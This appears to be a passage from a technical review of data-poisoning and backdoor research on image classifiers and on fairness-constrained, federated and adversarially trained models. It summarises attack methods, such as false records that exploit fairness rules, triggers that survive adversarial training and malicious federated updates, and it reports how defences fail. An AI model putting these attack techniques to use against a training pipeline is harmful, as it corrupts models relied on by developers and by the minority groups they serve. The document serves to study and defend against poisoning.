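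### Combining EPIc with Just Train Twice

A developer who wants both kinds of robustness could use a defence to keep poison out of the amplified set. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues tried this with the Waterbirds backdoor. They ran EPIc to flag suspicious images, then removed them from the error set of Just Train Twice, so the second model trained on only one copy of each. Running EPIc for longer flags more images. The "perfect detector" in the table flags all the poisoned images and nothing else.

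| EPIc setting | WGA | ASR | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not used | 78.0% ± 4.1 | 20.4% ± 5.9 | 86.7% |
| Stopped at epoch 3 | 76.5% ± 3.8 | 14.8% ± 4.0 | 91.9% |
| Stopped at epoch 5 | 73.4% ± 7.4 | 6.7% ± 1.7 | 82.8% |
| Stopped at epoch 7 | 42.3% ± 6.6 | 0.9% ± 0.6 | 93.4% |
| Perfect detector | 81.4% ± 0.9 | 0.5% ± 0.3 | 91.0% |

Bringing the attack success rate below 1% lowered worst-group accuracy by more than 35 points, to 42.3%. That is far below even the 60.0% and 72.6% that earlier studies reported for ordinary training on clean data. Such a low result is plausible because Just Train Twice still copies the other images it selects. If EPIc flagged all the poison and all the waterbirds on land but nothing else, waterbirds on land would make up about 0.17% of the second training set, compared with 1.2% of the original one.

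The intermediate setting, stopping at epoch 5, looks more useful. It cut the attack's success rate by two-thirds and lowered worst-group accuracy by 4.6 points, a difference within the variation between runs. Some developers might accept that compromise, although a backdoor that works on one image in fifteen is still a serious flaw. The results with a perfect detector show that a defence can, in principle, stop the attack and preserve worst-group accuracy, and that the difficulty is telling poisoned examples from minority-group ones.

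*FR-Train* (2020) similarly reports that adding a sanitization step to fairness methods did not always improve accuracy and fairness on poisoned data, and sometimes lowered both.

### A privacy filter that removes minority examples

Filtering can harm minority groups even without an attacker. Differential privacy limits how much any single training example can affect the finished model, usually by capping each example's gradient and adding random noise. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, August 2026) adds a filter to this kind of training. At regular intervals, the filter scores each example, for instance by the size of its gradient or by how much higher the model scores another label than the example's own, and removes the examples with the highest scores. The per-class version removes the same number from each class.

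Modi and colleagues tested the filter on ColoredMNIST, a set of coloured handwritten digits that the model must classify as even or odd. Most even digits are one colour and most odd digits are the other, so colour is a spurious feature. The table shows the share of each group that the filter removed.

| Share of each class in its majority colour | Even, minority | Odd, minority | Even, majority | Odd, majority |
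|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 100% | 100% | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| 95% | 27.6% | 21.4% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 12.2% | 8.6% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| 75% | 4.3% | 3.2% | 0.8% | 1.1% |

These figures imply that the filter removed about 1.6% to 1.7% of each class in every test. When a minority group made up only 0.5% of its class, the number of examples removed was more than three times the size of the group. When the group made up 5%, between 65% and 83% of the removed examples came from it. Waterbirds on land are also about 5% of all waterbirds, and blond men are just under 6% of all blond people in CelebA. The datasets are too different to predict the losses there, but filtering even 2% of a class could matter for groups of this size. Modi and colleagues describe the effect as mild when minority groups are large enough or the filter removes few examples.

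Modi and colleagues argue that this bias is almost unavoidable, because a filter that protects privacy has to stop the model from memorizing individual examples, and models memorize minority examples more. To support this, they planted a test example, called a canary, and estimated how easily an auditor could tell from the finished model whether it had been in the training data. Without the filter, the estimated privacy loss ε was 1.145 for a canary from a minority group and 0.043 for one from a majority group. Roughly speaking, adding the minority canary made some outcome of training 3.1 times as likely, compared with 1.04 times for the majority canary. They calculated these values with common shortcuts, which they note can exaggerate the privacy loss.

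The argument that defences harm minority groups is stronger for privacy than for poisoning. Memorizing a genuine photograph of a waterbird on land can reveal that the photograph was in the training set, so removing it can protect privacy. A poisoning defence doesn't need to remove genuine photographs, and it harms minority groups only if it uses memorization or difficulty to identify the poison.

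### Defences that might spare minority groups

Defences such as Anti-Backdoor Learning that look for easily learned poison should rarely flag minority examples, although they would probably miss small attacks. On Waterbirds, they would be more likely to wrongly flag birds on matching backgrounds.

Other defences compare the training data with a small reference set of clean examples, typically between 10 and 1,000. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues expect these defences to remove minority examples too if the reference set has the same group proportions as the training data. For example, a random sample of 100 Waterbirds training images contains on average 1.2 waterbirds on land, and about 31% of such samples contain none. The researchers suggest using a reference set with equal numbers from every group, so that minority examples no longer look unusual.

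The reference set would also have to be free of poison. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which five defences of this kind failed when less than 1% of their reference set was poisoned. In the same work, professional annotators missed more than 86% of poisoned images that had altered pixels but correct labels.

Balancing the groups can make contamination worse. If a developer drew a balanced reference set from the backdoored Waterbirds data without checking it, about 11.5% of its images would be planted, as in DFR's balanced set.

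Han and colleagues' own defence, SAGE, uses a small set of examples that an expert has verified as clean or poisoned. For each remaining training image, it averages the expert's verdicts on the verified images, giving more weight to those more similar to that image. It found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images in every test of attacks without triggers on CIFAR-10 and discarded less than 2% of the training data.

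SAGE balances its clean examples by class but not by group. Ten clean waterbird images drawn at random would include, on average, only 0.5 images of waterbirds on land. If the attacker had altered images from that group, as in the targeted attack on Waterbirds, a genuine waterbird on land might resemble the verified poison more than any verified clean image. This could happen even if SAGE discards few images overall. Discarding 2% of CIFAR-10 would remove up to 1,000 images, of which about 500 could be clean. Those 500 would be 1% of the dataset, which is nearly the share of waterbirds on land in Waterbirds. Han and colleagues found that how the clean examples were distributed across classes mattered more than their number, which gives some reason to try balancing by group as well.

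The defences tested with known minority groups are EPIc, the three federated methods, STRIP and the privacy filter, though the privacy filter was tested without an attack. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues offer both alternatives, balanced reference sets and defences that look for easily learned poison, as hypotheses and did not test them. Han and colleagues tested SAGE on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, which have no predefined minority groups. The closest test of a balanced reference set is that of POTER, which kept worst-group accuracy high on Waterbirds and CelebA, but with random label errors instead of an attacker.

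## Poisoning of models trained under fairness requirements

Group-robust training protects small groups by changing how much each training example counts. Fairness-constrained training instead requires the finished model to treat two populations alike by some measure, and the developer looks for the most accurate model that meets this requirement. If one population is small, each of its training examples has a large effect on whether a model appears to meet the requirement, so an attacker who plants a few examples there can disqualify a good model.

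### How fairness rules differ from worst-group accuracy

Fairness researchers divide people by a protected attribute such as gender or race. A protected group is everyone with the same value of that attribute, whatever their class label, so in a task with two classes it combines two groups in the sense used so far. One class is usually the desirable outcome, such as getting a loan.

Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, study two widely used rules. Demographic parity requires a classifier h to approve the same share of each protected group:

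P(h(X) = 1 | A = 0) = P(h(X) = 1 | A = 1)

Here X is a person's data and A is the protected attribute. Equal opportunity makes the same comparison, but only among people whose correct label Y is 1, such as applicants who would repay a loan:

P(h(X) = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = P(h(X) = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1)

Equalized odds is stricter, because it also requires equal approval rates among people whose correct label is 0.

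None of these rules requires a model to be accurate. A model that approves a random half of all applicants satisfies all three but is right only half the time in each group. A model can also satisfy them by performing worse on the protected group it used to serve better, which does not raise worst-group accuracy.

### How 20 false records can cost 225 good borrowers a loan

Suppose a lender has data on 1,000 past applicants. The larger protected group has 900 members, half of whom would repay, and the smaller has 100 members, 20 of whom would repay. A model can predict perfectly who would repay. It may also use the protected attribute and make some decisions at random. An attacker then adds 20 records to the smaller group. They look exactly like applicants who would default but are labeled as applicants who would repay.

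Without a fairness rule, the best model gets the 20 false records wrong and treats all real applicants as before. But in the training data it now appears to approve only 20 of the 40 good borrowers in the smaller protected group, compared with all 450 in the larger one. The cheapest way to comply depends on the rule:

- **Equalized odds:** Approving the false records means approving real applicants who look the same and would default. The model would then have to approve an equal share of defaulters in the larger protected group. It is cheaper to refuse half of that group's good borrowers, which causes 225 errors.
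- **Equal opportunity:** This rule doesn't restrict the approval of defaulters, so the model can approve everyone in the smaller protected group, which causes 80 errors.
- **Demographic parity:** Labels are irrelevant to this rule. Even without the attack, the model has to approve 30 defaulters in the smaller protected group to bring its approval rate up to 50%. The false records raise that number to 32.

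Group DRO aims to maximize worst-group accuracy. A model that achieved this would approve a third of the smaller protected group's apparent defaulters and leave decisions for the larger protected group unchanged. The table shows accuracy on the 1,000 real applicants.

| Training goal | Without poison | With 20 false records |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 100% | 100% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 100% | 97.3% |
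| Demographic parity | 97.0% | 96.8% |
| Equal opportunity | 100% | 92.0% |
| Equalized odds | 100% | 77.5% |

The equalized-odds model is also unfair. It satisfies equalized odds on the poisoned data, but it approves all the real good borrowers in the smaller protected group and only half of those in the larger one.

### Attacks on equalized odds

In *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning*, Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) tested such attacks on two datasets. The first was the COMPAS data on reoffending, with race as the protected attribute. The second was Adult, where the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year and the protected attribute is gender. All the models were logistic regressions, a simple kind of linear classifier.

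The attacker knew the clean training data and the fairness rule, and could add examples equal to 10% of the clean data, or about 9% of the combined training set. In the weaker attack, the attacker chose real examples from a separate pool and kept their labels, while the stronger attack also allowed flipping labels. At each step, the attack algorithm picks the example that most increases a weighted sum of the model's loss and its violation of the fairness rule, then updates its own copy of the model.

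The next table shows test accuracy, averaged over 100 runs on COMPAS and 50 on Adult. The "gap" is the largest difference in error rates between the protected groups that the developer allows on the training data. Each attack column gives the lowest accuracy that any tested algorithm achieved.

| Dataset and rule | No attack | Examples chosen | Examples and labels chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, no rule | 93.7% | 87.6% | 84.8% |
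| COMPAS, gap up to 0.1 | 94.0% | 80.6% | 76.3% |
| COMPAS, gap up to 0.01 | 93.5% | 73.1% | 71.0% |
| COMPAS, no gap | 87.4% | 70.8% | 68.3% |
| Adult, no rule | 94.3% | 94.0% | 89.3% |
| Adult, gap up to 0.1 | 94.3% | 92.3% | 85.5% |
| Adult, gap up to 0.01 | 93.8% | 91.7% | 80.9% |
| Adult, no gap | 92.7% | 89.3% | 81.1% |

The constrained models lost more accuracy in every comparison. On COMPAS, an attacker who chose examples lowered accuracy by 6.1 percentage points for the unconstrained model and by 20.4 points for the model allowed a fairness gap of up to 0.01. The constrained models were tested against three attack algorithms and the unconstrained model against one, but this explains only part of the difference, because the algorithm used on both still lowered the constrained model's accuracy by 15.5 points.

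Chang and colleagues write that requiring exact fairness leads to the largest drop in accuracy. In their figures, models trained under this requirement usually have the lowest accuracy under attack, but they also start with lower accuracy. The largest drops from starting accuracy mostly occur when the allowed fairness gap is up to 0.01.

Choosing examples also made the models less fair. On COMPAS, it raised the fairness gap on test data from 0.06 to 0.37 for the model constrained to keep the gap within 0.01. The unconstrained model's gap rose only from 0.21 to 0.26, so the constrained model became the less fair of the two. The effect on Adult was much smaller.

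The detailed results are consistent with the loan example. The most effective attack algorithm placed most of its poisoned examples in the smallest group, people with a positive label in the smaller protected group. On COMPAS, this group had about 150 clean training examples, and the attacker could add about 211 poisoned examples in total. Unconstrained models got nearly all the poisoned examples wrong, while models allowed a fairness gap of up to 0.01 got about 20% right. The constrained models also lost more accuracy in the larger protected group than in the smaller one.

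The way the data was prepared probably exaggerates the effect. Chang and colleagues took the examples that were hardest for a model to classify, 40% of COMPAS and 10% of Adult, out of the clean training and test data and put them in the attacker's pool. These hard examples made up 80% of the COMPAS pool. An attacker who only chose examples could therefore draw on kinds of people who were nearly absent from the clean training and test data. On the full COMPAS data, logistic regression reaches only 66.6% accuracy, so accuracy could not fall from 93.5% to 73.1% there.

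Examples selected at random from the same pool lowered the COMPAS model's accuracy by 4.3 points when its fairness gap was limited to 0.01, but did not lower the unconstrained model's accuracy. So unusual examples can hurt a constrained model even if nobody selects them to do harm.

### FR-Train's attack and repair

*FR-Train* begins with a small example of five men and five women applying for loans. A classifier approves everyone who scores above a cut-off. Without a fairness requirement, the best cut-off classifies all ten people correctly but approves 80% of the men and 40% of the women. A cut-off that gives equal approval rates classifies eight people correctly. After an attacker flips the labels of two men, the classifier without the fairness requirement still gets nine people right, but the fair one gets only six right.

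The experiments use demographic parity, measured as the lower approval rate divided by the higher one. The attacker flips 10% of the training labels, all within one protected group, choosing the flips that most reduce accuracy. The table gives accuracy on clean test data before and after the attack. The middle three rows show existing fairness methods.

| Method | Synthetic data | COMPAS | Adult |
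|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, no rule | 88.5% → 81.9% | 67.4% → 63.1% | 84.7% → 81.9% |
| Fairness Constraints | 80.6% → 76.0% | 68.2% → 61.2% | 82.6% → 80.1% |
| Label Bias Correction | 76.0% → 71.5% | 67.1% → 67.1% | 82.5% → 79.2% |
| Adversarial Debiasing | 81.1% → 76.9% | 68.0% → 57.0% | 76.7% → 56.3% |
| FR-Train | 80.7% → 81.4% | 67.6% → 67.0% | 82.4% → 80.9% |

The fairness methods lost more accuracy than logistic regression in four of nine comparisons, so the evidence is much more mixed than for equalized odds. On Adult, though, their approval ratios also fell, from 0.83–0.85 to 0.74–0.76. The pattern is weaker than in the experiments of Chang and colleagues, possibly because demographic parity is less sensitive to false labels, as in the loan example, and because this attack targets accuracy without exploiting the fairness rule.

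The repair trains the classifier against two further networks. One is trained to predict a person's protected attribute from the classifier's prediction. The other is trained to distinguish training examples paired with the classifier's predictions from clean validation examples paired with their true labels. Training the classifier to make both tasks hard pushes its predictions towards fairness and towards the pattern in the clean data. The second network's output also weights the training examples, so those that look clean count for more.

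On poisoned COMPAS data, accuracy was 67.0% with the full method, 62.4% without these weights and 58.0% without the second network. Like the repairs for label noise, the second network needs trusted data. For the two real datasets, paid online workers labelled a validation set equal to 5% of the training data, with up to 11 answers per example. Using the true labels instead improved accuracy by at most 0.4 points. On the synthetic data, a validation set equal to only 0.1% of the training data made results worse unless the developer reduced the second network's influence.

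Over ten repeated runs on poisoned data, the method's average accuracy was 80.5% on the synthetic data, 65.3% on COMPAS and 79.6% on Adult, each lower than the figure in the table. On Adult, it lost 2.8 points, the same as logistic regression, but it kept a high approval ratio, averaging 0.87, while logistic regression's was only 0.19 after the attack.

### What an attacker can force in theory

Konstantinov and Lampert study what any learning method could achieve when an attacker corrupts some of the training data. In their model, each training example is selected at random with probability α. The attacker knows the data distribution and the learning method, and can change the selected examples in any way, including by falsifying the protected attribute.

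Konstantinov and Lampert prove that when an attacker can manipulate part of the training data, no learning method can guarantee a result close to the best combination of accuracy and fairness, even with unlimited data. The unavoidable extra unfairness is inversely proportional to the smaller protected group's share of the data. In some situations, the attacker can make every method return a classifier that is as accurate as possible but very unfair, so a developer who monitors only accuracy would not notice. The paper also shows that two natural learning methods match these limits up to constant factors.

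Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise*, give a formula that shows why small protected groups are vulnerable. If a protected group makes up a share r of the clean data, an attacker can change the approval rate that a fixed classifier appears to have in it by at most

α / ((1 − α)r + α)

If the attacker puts every corrupted example in the protected group, the false share of that group's data depends on the group's size. When 1% of the training data is corrupted (α = 1%), that share is about 2% for a group with half the data, 17% for a group with 5%, and 50% for a group with 1%.

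According to Blum and colleagues, the earlier paper implies that the loss of accuracy can be Ω(1) for both demographic parity and equal opportunity, meaning that the worst-case loss stays above some fixed amount however small α is. The result applies to proper learners, which must return a classifier from a fixed list, and to data with very unequal protected groups. If corruption makes the only good classifier on the list look unfair, the learner has to return a bad one.

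Blum and colleagues let the learner randomize each classifier h on the list. With probability 1 − p, the randomized classifier outputs h's prediction. Otherwise, it approves with probability q, regardless of the person's data. The learner can choose different values of p and q for each protected group.

Suppose a classifier h approves half of each protected group, the smaller group makes up 4% of the clean data, and the attacker controls a fraction α = 1% of the training data. The attacker adds people whom h rejects to the smaller group until they make up about 20% of its data. The group's approval rate then appears to be 40%, so a proper learner that must equalize approval rates exactly has to discard h. A randomized learner can keep h and automatically approve a random sixth of the smaller group, which brings the apparent rate back to 50% (5/6 × 40% + 1/6). Half of those people would have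 been approved anyway, so only a twelfth of the group's decisions change. That is 0.33% of all decisions, so accuracy can fall by at most 0.33 percentage points.

The same reasoning explains the general result for demographic parity. A smaller protected group's data is easier to distort, but correcting the distortion affects fewer people, so the two effects roughly cancel. The loss is at most proportional to α, which is the best possible rate even without a fairness rule.

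Blum and colleagues prove that under equal opportunity, the worst-case loss of accuracy is proportional to √α, where α is the fraction of training data corrupted. Ignoring constants, 1% corruption could then reduce accuracy by about 10 points, rather than the 1 point lost if the loss were proportional to α. The square root can be roughly derived by supposing that the smaller protected group makes up a fraction r of the data. The learner can give up on accuracy in that group, losing about r in overall accuracy, or lower the larger group's approval rate to match the smaller group's distorted one, losing about α/r. The attacker does best when the two losses are equal, at r = √α.

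Equalized odds rules out the first option, and the loss can again be Ω(1) even with randomization. In the loan example, if the smaller protected group had only 10 members, 2 of whom would repay, two false records would be enough to lower accuracy by about 25 points. Randomization did not prevent the losses in Chang and colleagues' experiments, where the constrained models used it.

Blum and colleagues also prove an Ω(1) loss for minimax error, a rule that concerns the protected group with the highest error rate and is therefore similar to Group DRO. The theorem describes the worst case over all data distributions, so it does not predict the loss on a benchmark such as Waterbirds.

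Randomization protects accuracy more than fairness. Blum and colleagues' guarantee requires the classifier to satisfy the rule on the corrupted data and to be accurate on the clean data. In the example with p = 1/6, the repaired classifier approves about 58% of the real members of the smaller protected group and 50% of the larger one. The more optimistic result therefore doesn't remove the unfairness that Konstantinov and Lampert prove unavoidable. The classifier also requires the protected attribute for each decision and can give two identical applicants different answers, which a lender might find hard to defend.

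### Malicious clients in q-fair federated learning

In federated learning, fairness can mean that the shared model works well for every client. If client i has an average loss Fᵢ, q-fair federated learning minimizes

(1/m) · Σ Fᵢ^(q+1) / (q + 1)

over all m clients. Each client's influence on the model is then multiplied by Fᵢ^q. With q = 0 this is ordinary averaging. With q = 1, a client with a loss of 2.0 has four times the weight of one with a loss of 0.5, and a very large q lets the worst-off client dominate, much as in Group DRO.

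*FUSE* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines a setting where the server sees only the clients' weighted updates. This makes it hard to tell whether a large update comes from an honest client with a high loss or from an attacker who has scaled up a harmful update. The same difficulty causes aggregation defences to harm minority groups.

In the experiments, ten of 100 honest clients took part in each round, together with four malicious clients that could send any update. With q = 1 and no defence, four of the seven attacks brought accuracy on CIFAR-10 below 15% or stopped every run before the end. One of these attacks sends the honest clients' average update multiplied by −3. Four such updates outweigh the ten honest ones (10 − 12 = −2), so the model moves in the wrong direction.

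The method was also unstable without attackers. On EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters in 47 classes, its accuracy averaged 63.8% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 34.5. Four runs at about 79% and one at 2.1%, the accuracy of random guessing, would produce these figures. Accuracy was higher and steadier, at 74.9% ± 2.5, when the malicious clients sent the honest average with its sign reversed. This attack shortens each step to 6/14 of its normal length, so overly large steps probably caused the failed run.

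The defence, also called FUSE, gives the server 20 trusted examples per class, from which it computes how training on each class would change the model. An honest update should be close to a mixture of these changes. The server then works in three stages:

1. It rejects updates whose mixture weights add up to more than 2.5 times the median.
2. It rejects the updates that fit no mixture well, until it has removed as many as the assumed number of attackers.
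3. It estimates the remaining clients' losses and shortens the step to offset the extra weight.

The table compares undefended q-fair learning with FUSE. The last column uses the most damaging of the seven attacks in each run.

| Dataset | q-fair, no attackers | FUSE, no attackers | FUSE, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 77.0% ± 8.6 | 82.3% ± 0.5 | 73.9% ± 9.1 |
| MNIST | 94.9% ± 1.3 | 93.8% ± 0.1 | 92.4% ± 0.3 |
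| EMNIST | 63.8% ± 34.5 | 79.1% ± 2.1 | 78.3% ± 2.3 |
| AG News | 81.5% ± 3.0 | 82.3% ± 1.3 | 77.8% ± 4.4 |

FUSE rejected 86% to nearly 100% of the malicious updates, depending on the dataset, and at most 10% of the updates from the honest clients with the highest losses. An older defence that discards the largest updates rejected 22% to 36% of these honest updates. But under one attack on AG News, FUSE rejected 68% of the high-loss honest updates and none of the malicious ones. An attack designed to look like a plausible mixture reduced FUSE's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 65.6%. The server also rejects honest clients when it overestimates the number of attackers.

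These results do not establish that q-fair weighting makes attacks stronger. An attacker who can send any update can also make it arbitrarily large under ordinary averaging, so the weighting mainly makes a large malicious update harder to recognize. An attack in which a client follows the protocol but trains on false labels would be closer to the attacks on Just Train Twice. With q = 1, a loss of 2.4 on those labels would give that client eight times the weight of a client with a loss of 0.3. Sun and colleagues did not test this case, because all seven of their attacks corrupt the updates directly.

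## How other robustness methods create or remove weaknesses

Fairness rules and group-robust training can both expose a model to attacks that ordinary training does not. Adversarial training, which makes a model resistant to small changes in its inputs, also strengthens some poisoning attacks, though it blocks others. Its effect seems to depend largely on whether the model trains on alterations large enough, and of the right kind, to cancel the attacker's changes to the training data.

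### Training on inputs altered to fool the model

Adversarial training replaces each example's loss with its loss under the worst permitted alteration:

minimize over θ: (1/n) · Σ max_{‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε} ℓ(xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ; θ)

Here δᵢ is the alteration to input xᵢ, and ε limits its size. The usual limit, written L∞, lets each pixel value change by at most ε. On CIFAR-10, ε is typically 8/255, or 8 steps on the 0–255 scale. An L2 limit instead restricts the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Finding the worst alteration exactly is impractical for a neural network, so developers approximate it by taking several small steps that raise the loss and clipping the result to stay within the limit. Group DRO takes a maximum over groups, whereas adversarial training takes a maximum over the possible alterations to each example and weights all examples equally.

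*Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2022) uses a simple model to show how this affects the features a classifier uses. The label is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label on average, and many weak features average η times the label, where η is small. Suppose η is 0.1, there are 300 weak features, and each feature has noise with a standard deviation of 1/3. The best ordinary classifier uses all 301 features and is almost always right. An attacker who can shift each feature by 0.2 can change every weak feature's average from 0.1 to −0.1 times the label, which reduces accuracy to about 0.1%.

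A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 99.9% of the time without an attack and 99.2% of the time with one. Adversarial training with a budget of 0.2 produces this classifier because the allowed changes cancel the weak features completely. In this model, adversarial training discards features smaller than its budget and relies on the larger ones.

### Poison that makes training data easier

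An attacker can exploit this by enlarging the weak features before training. If the attacker shifts every feature by 0.2 towards the correct label, the averages become 1.2 and 0.3. Adversarial training with a budget of 0.2 subtracts 0.2 from each, leaving 1.0 and 0.1, the averages of the original data. Training then produces the ordinary classifier, which fails when someone alters its inputs. Tao and colleagues prove that this happens in their model and that a budget of ε + η, here 0.3, prevents it.

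They also prove that a budget of 2ε is enough for any data and any attack limited to ε. Each altered training image lies within ε of its original, so everything within ε of the original lies within 2ε of the altered image.

In experiments on real images, Tao and colleagues changed each training image by up to 8/255 to make it easier for a helper model to classify, while keeping the labels correct. They then applied adversarial training with the usual limit of 8/255. The table shows accuracy after training on clean and altered data. AutoAttack is a standard combination of attacks on test images.

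| Dataset | Accuracy on unaltered test images | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.2% → 88.1% | 47.0% → 35.4% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 94.0% → 96.1% | 50.5% → 35.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 56.2% → 62.2% | 24.3% → 18.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 49.3% → 55.9% | 18.5% → 12.5% |

The poisoned models lost between 23% and 32% of their accuracy under attack, while their ordinary accuracy rose. A developer who checked only ordinary accuracy would have thought the poisoned data was better. Adversarial training still had some benefit. Under a somewhat weaker attack, the poisoned CIFAR-10 model classified 37.6% of images correctly, compared with 0% for an ordinarily trained model.

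Raising the training budget to 14/255 restored accuracy under AutoAttack to 48.6% on CIFAR-10, at the cost of lowering ordinary accuracy to 80.0%.

This attack needs far more access than the backdoors discussed earlier, because Tao and colleagues altered the whole training set. When 80% of the images were clean, accuracy under the weaker attack was 50.56%, almost the same as the 50.63% with entirely clean data. An attacker who controls only 1% of the data would therefore probably achieve nothing. Tao and colleagues instead consider an organization that publishes data but wants to stop competitors from building robust models with it.

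The same experiments show adversarial training removing a weakness. Four older attacks alter training images to ruin a model's ordinary accuracy. With standard training on CIFAR-10, they cut accuracy from 94.2% to between 8.6% and 22.7%. Adversarial training on the same poisoned data gave accuracy between 77.4% and 83.7%, close to the 82.2% from adversarial training on clean data.

### Why the backdoor experiments disagree

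Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, found that adversarial training made backdoors much more effective. They put a small sticker on images of one class, without changing any labels, and measured how often the sticker made the model assign other images to that class. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, found nearly the opposite with handwritten digits, using a faint X as the trigger and giving the poisoned images false labels.

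Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, then tried training with spatial alterations, which move pixels slightly, as well as with changes to pixel values. The table compares the three studies. Budgets for MNIST use a scale from 0 to 1.

| Experiment | Poisoned images | Trigger | Alterations in training | ASR, ordinary | ASR, adversarial |
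|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weng, MNIST | 5%, correct labels | Sticker | L∞, 0.3 | 17.2% | 67.2% |
| Weng, CIFAR-10 | 5%, correct labels | Sticker | L∞, 8/255 | 64.1% | 99.9% |
| Weng, ImageNet | 5%, correct labels | Sticker | L∞, 8/255 | 3.9% | 65.4% |
| Manoj and Blum, MNIST | 5–30%, false labels | Faint X | L∞, 0.3 | 100% | 0–5% |
| Gao, CIFAR-10 | 0.5%, correct labels | Checkerboard patch | L∞, 12/255 | 100% | 100% |
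| Gao, CIFAR-10 | 0.5%, correct labels | Checkerboard patch | Spatial | 100% | 3.0% |
| Gao, CIFAR-10 | 5%, false labels | Faint picture over the whole image | L∞, 4/255 | 98.5% | 4.6% |

The X in Manoj and Blum's experiment changes each pixel by at most 0.3, which is exactly the largest change their adversarial training allows. The training can therefore add the X to a correctly labelled 5 or erase it from a poisoned 5 labelled "0", so the X no longer helps predict the label. Without the X, the poisoned image is an ordinary 5 with a false label, which conflicts with the labels of thousands of genuine 5s.

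The training errors support this explanation. With 5%, 15%, 20% and 30% of the data poisoned, the adversarially trained model misclassified 7%, 17%, 22% and 33% of the training images. Each figure is two or three points above the poisoned share, so the model apparently did not fit the poisoned images. An ordinarily trained model misclassified only 1% at every poisoning rate. Manoj and Blum suggest treating an unusually high training error under adversarial training as a warning, and they prove that this works under certain assumptions, including that the developer knows which triggers are possible.

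Alterations of 8/255 cannot erase a high-contrast sticker. Weng and colleagues argue that adversarially trained models rely on robust features, which small alterations do not destroy, and that the sticker is one. The correct labels probably matter too. An ordinary model can learn to recognize a poisoned dog picture from the dog, and the sticker then does little to reduce the loss further. Adversarial training keeps altering the dog, so the loss stays high, and a sticker that survives the alterations still helps reduce it. If this is right, the attack benefits from hard examples, as it does with Just Train Twice, but here the training method makes them hard.

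The explanation is incomplete, because adversarial training also strengthened a trigger that looks fragile. The trigger set the blue values in a small region to zero, and its success rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 33.5% to 72.4%. The paper's NeurIPS meta-review (2020) recommended the narrower claim that robust models rely on different features from ordinary models and are therefore more likely to pick up triggers that agree with the label. That claim fits the evidence better than a general conflict between the two kinds of robustness.

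Gao and colleagues call the earlier findings incomplete because the result depends on the size of the perturbation budget. In their experiments, the patch backdoor succeeded 100% of the time with an L∞ budget of 12/255. It almost never succeeded with 16/255, but ordinary accuracy also fell to about 70% at that budget. However, Weng and colleagues had reported a test with 16/255 on CIFAR-10 in their supplement, and the backdoor still succeeded 100% of the time.

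The difference in poisoning rates may explain this contradiction. Each CIFAR-10 class has a tenth of the training images. Weng and colleagues poisoned 5% of the dataset, all within a single class, which put the sticker on half of that class. Gao and colleagues poisoned 0.5% of the dataset, or one in 20 images in the class. A larger budget may stop the model from learning a rare trigger but not one that appears on half of the class. Neither study varied the budget and the poisoning rate together, and differences between the triggers could also contribute.

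Adversarial training can also strengthen the attack at the smaller, standard budget. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the attack's success rate in Weng and colleagues' experiments rose from 15.2% under ordinary training to 88.9% under adversarial training. Their ImageNet poisoning rates are harder to interpret. They mention 1,000 classes, and no single class in such a dataset contains 5% of the images, so they must have measured the rate in some other way.

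Spatial alterations distort a patch even if its pixels have high contrast, which probably explains why they work where changes to pixel values fail. They were much less effective when the trigger was a faint picture spread over the whole image, and that attack still succeeded about 80% of the time. Random alterations worked poorly compared with worst-case ones. Random pixel movements lowered ordinary accuracy to about 84%, as spatial adversarial training did, but the patch backdoor still succeeded 45.0% of the time.

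Since a developer does not know the trigger in advance, Gao and colleagues combined both kinds of alteration. Across seven backdoors on CIFAR-10, this lowered the average success rate from 97.2% to 2.4%, but it also lowered ordinary accuracy from 94.4% to 81.6%, a large loss for a developer who doesn't otherwise need adversarial robustness. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 75.9% to 56.2%, and one backdoor still succeeded 22.9% of the time. The journal version, *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Backdoor Attacks*, likewise concludes that common alterations work only against certain trigger patterns.

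### Effects on other backdoor defences

Weng and colleagues also report that adversarial training makes some backdoor defences useless. One of these, spectral signatures, removes images whose internal representations in the model are unusual. When 5%, 1% and 0.5% of CIFAR-10 images were poisoned but correctly labelled, 50.1%, 10.6% and 5.2% of the images it removed were poisoned. Removing images from the target class at random would give 50%, 10% and 5%, so the defence did almost no better than chance.

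Neural cleansing, another defence, was more effective on adversarially trained models. It reconstructs possible triggers from a finished model and then retrains the model to ignore them. Against a complex watermark on CIFAR-10, it lowered the attack's success rate from 99.7% to 39.3% for an ordinarily trained model and from 92.7% to 1.2% for an adversarially trained one.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of adversarial training, because the ordinary models were trained on poisoned images with false labels and the adversarially trained models on poisoned images with correct labels. Poisoned images with correct labels resemble the rest of their class, which alone could make them harder to find.

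### When adversarial training strengthens a shortcut

A background can act like a trigger if it is easier to detect than the bird. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) analysed linear regression on data with core features, which belong to the task, and spurious ones. They found that adversarial training with an L2 limit increases reliance on spurious features. So does training with an L1 limit, which restricts the total size of all changes. With an L∞ limit, this happens only if the spurious features have a larger scale than the core features.

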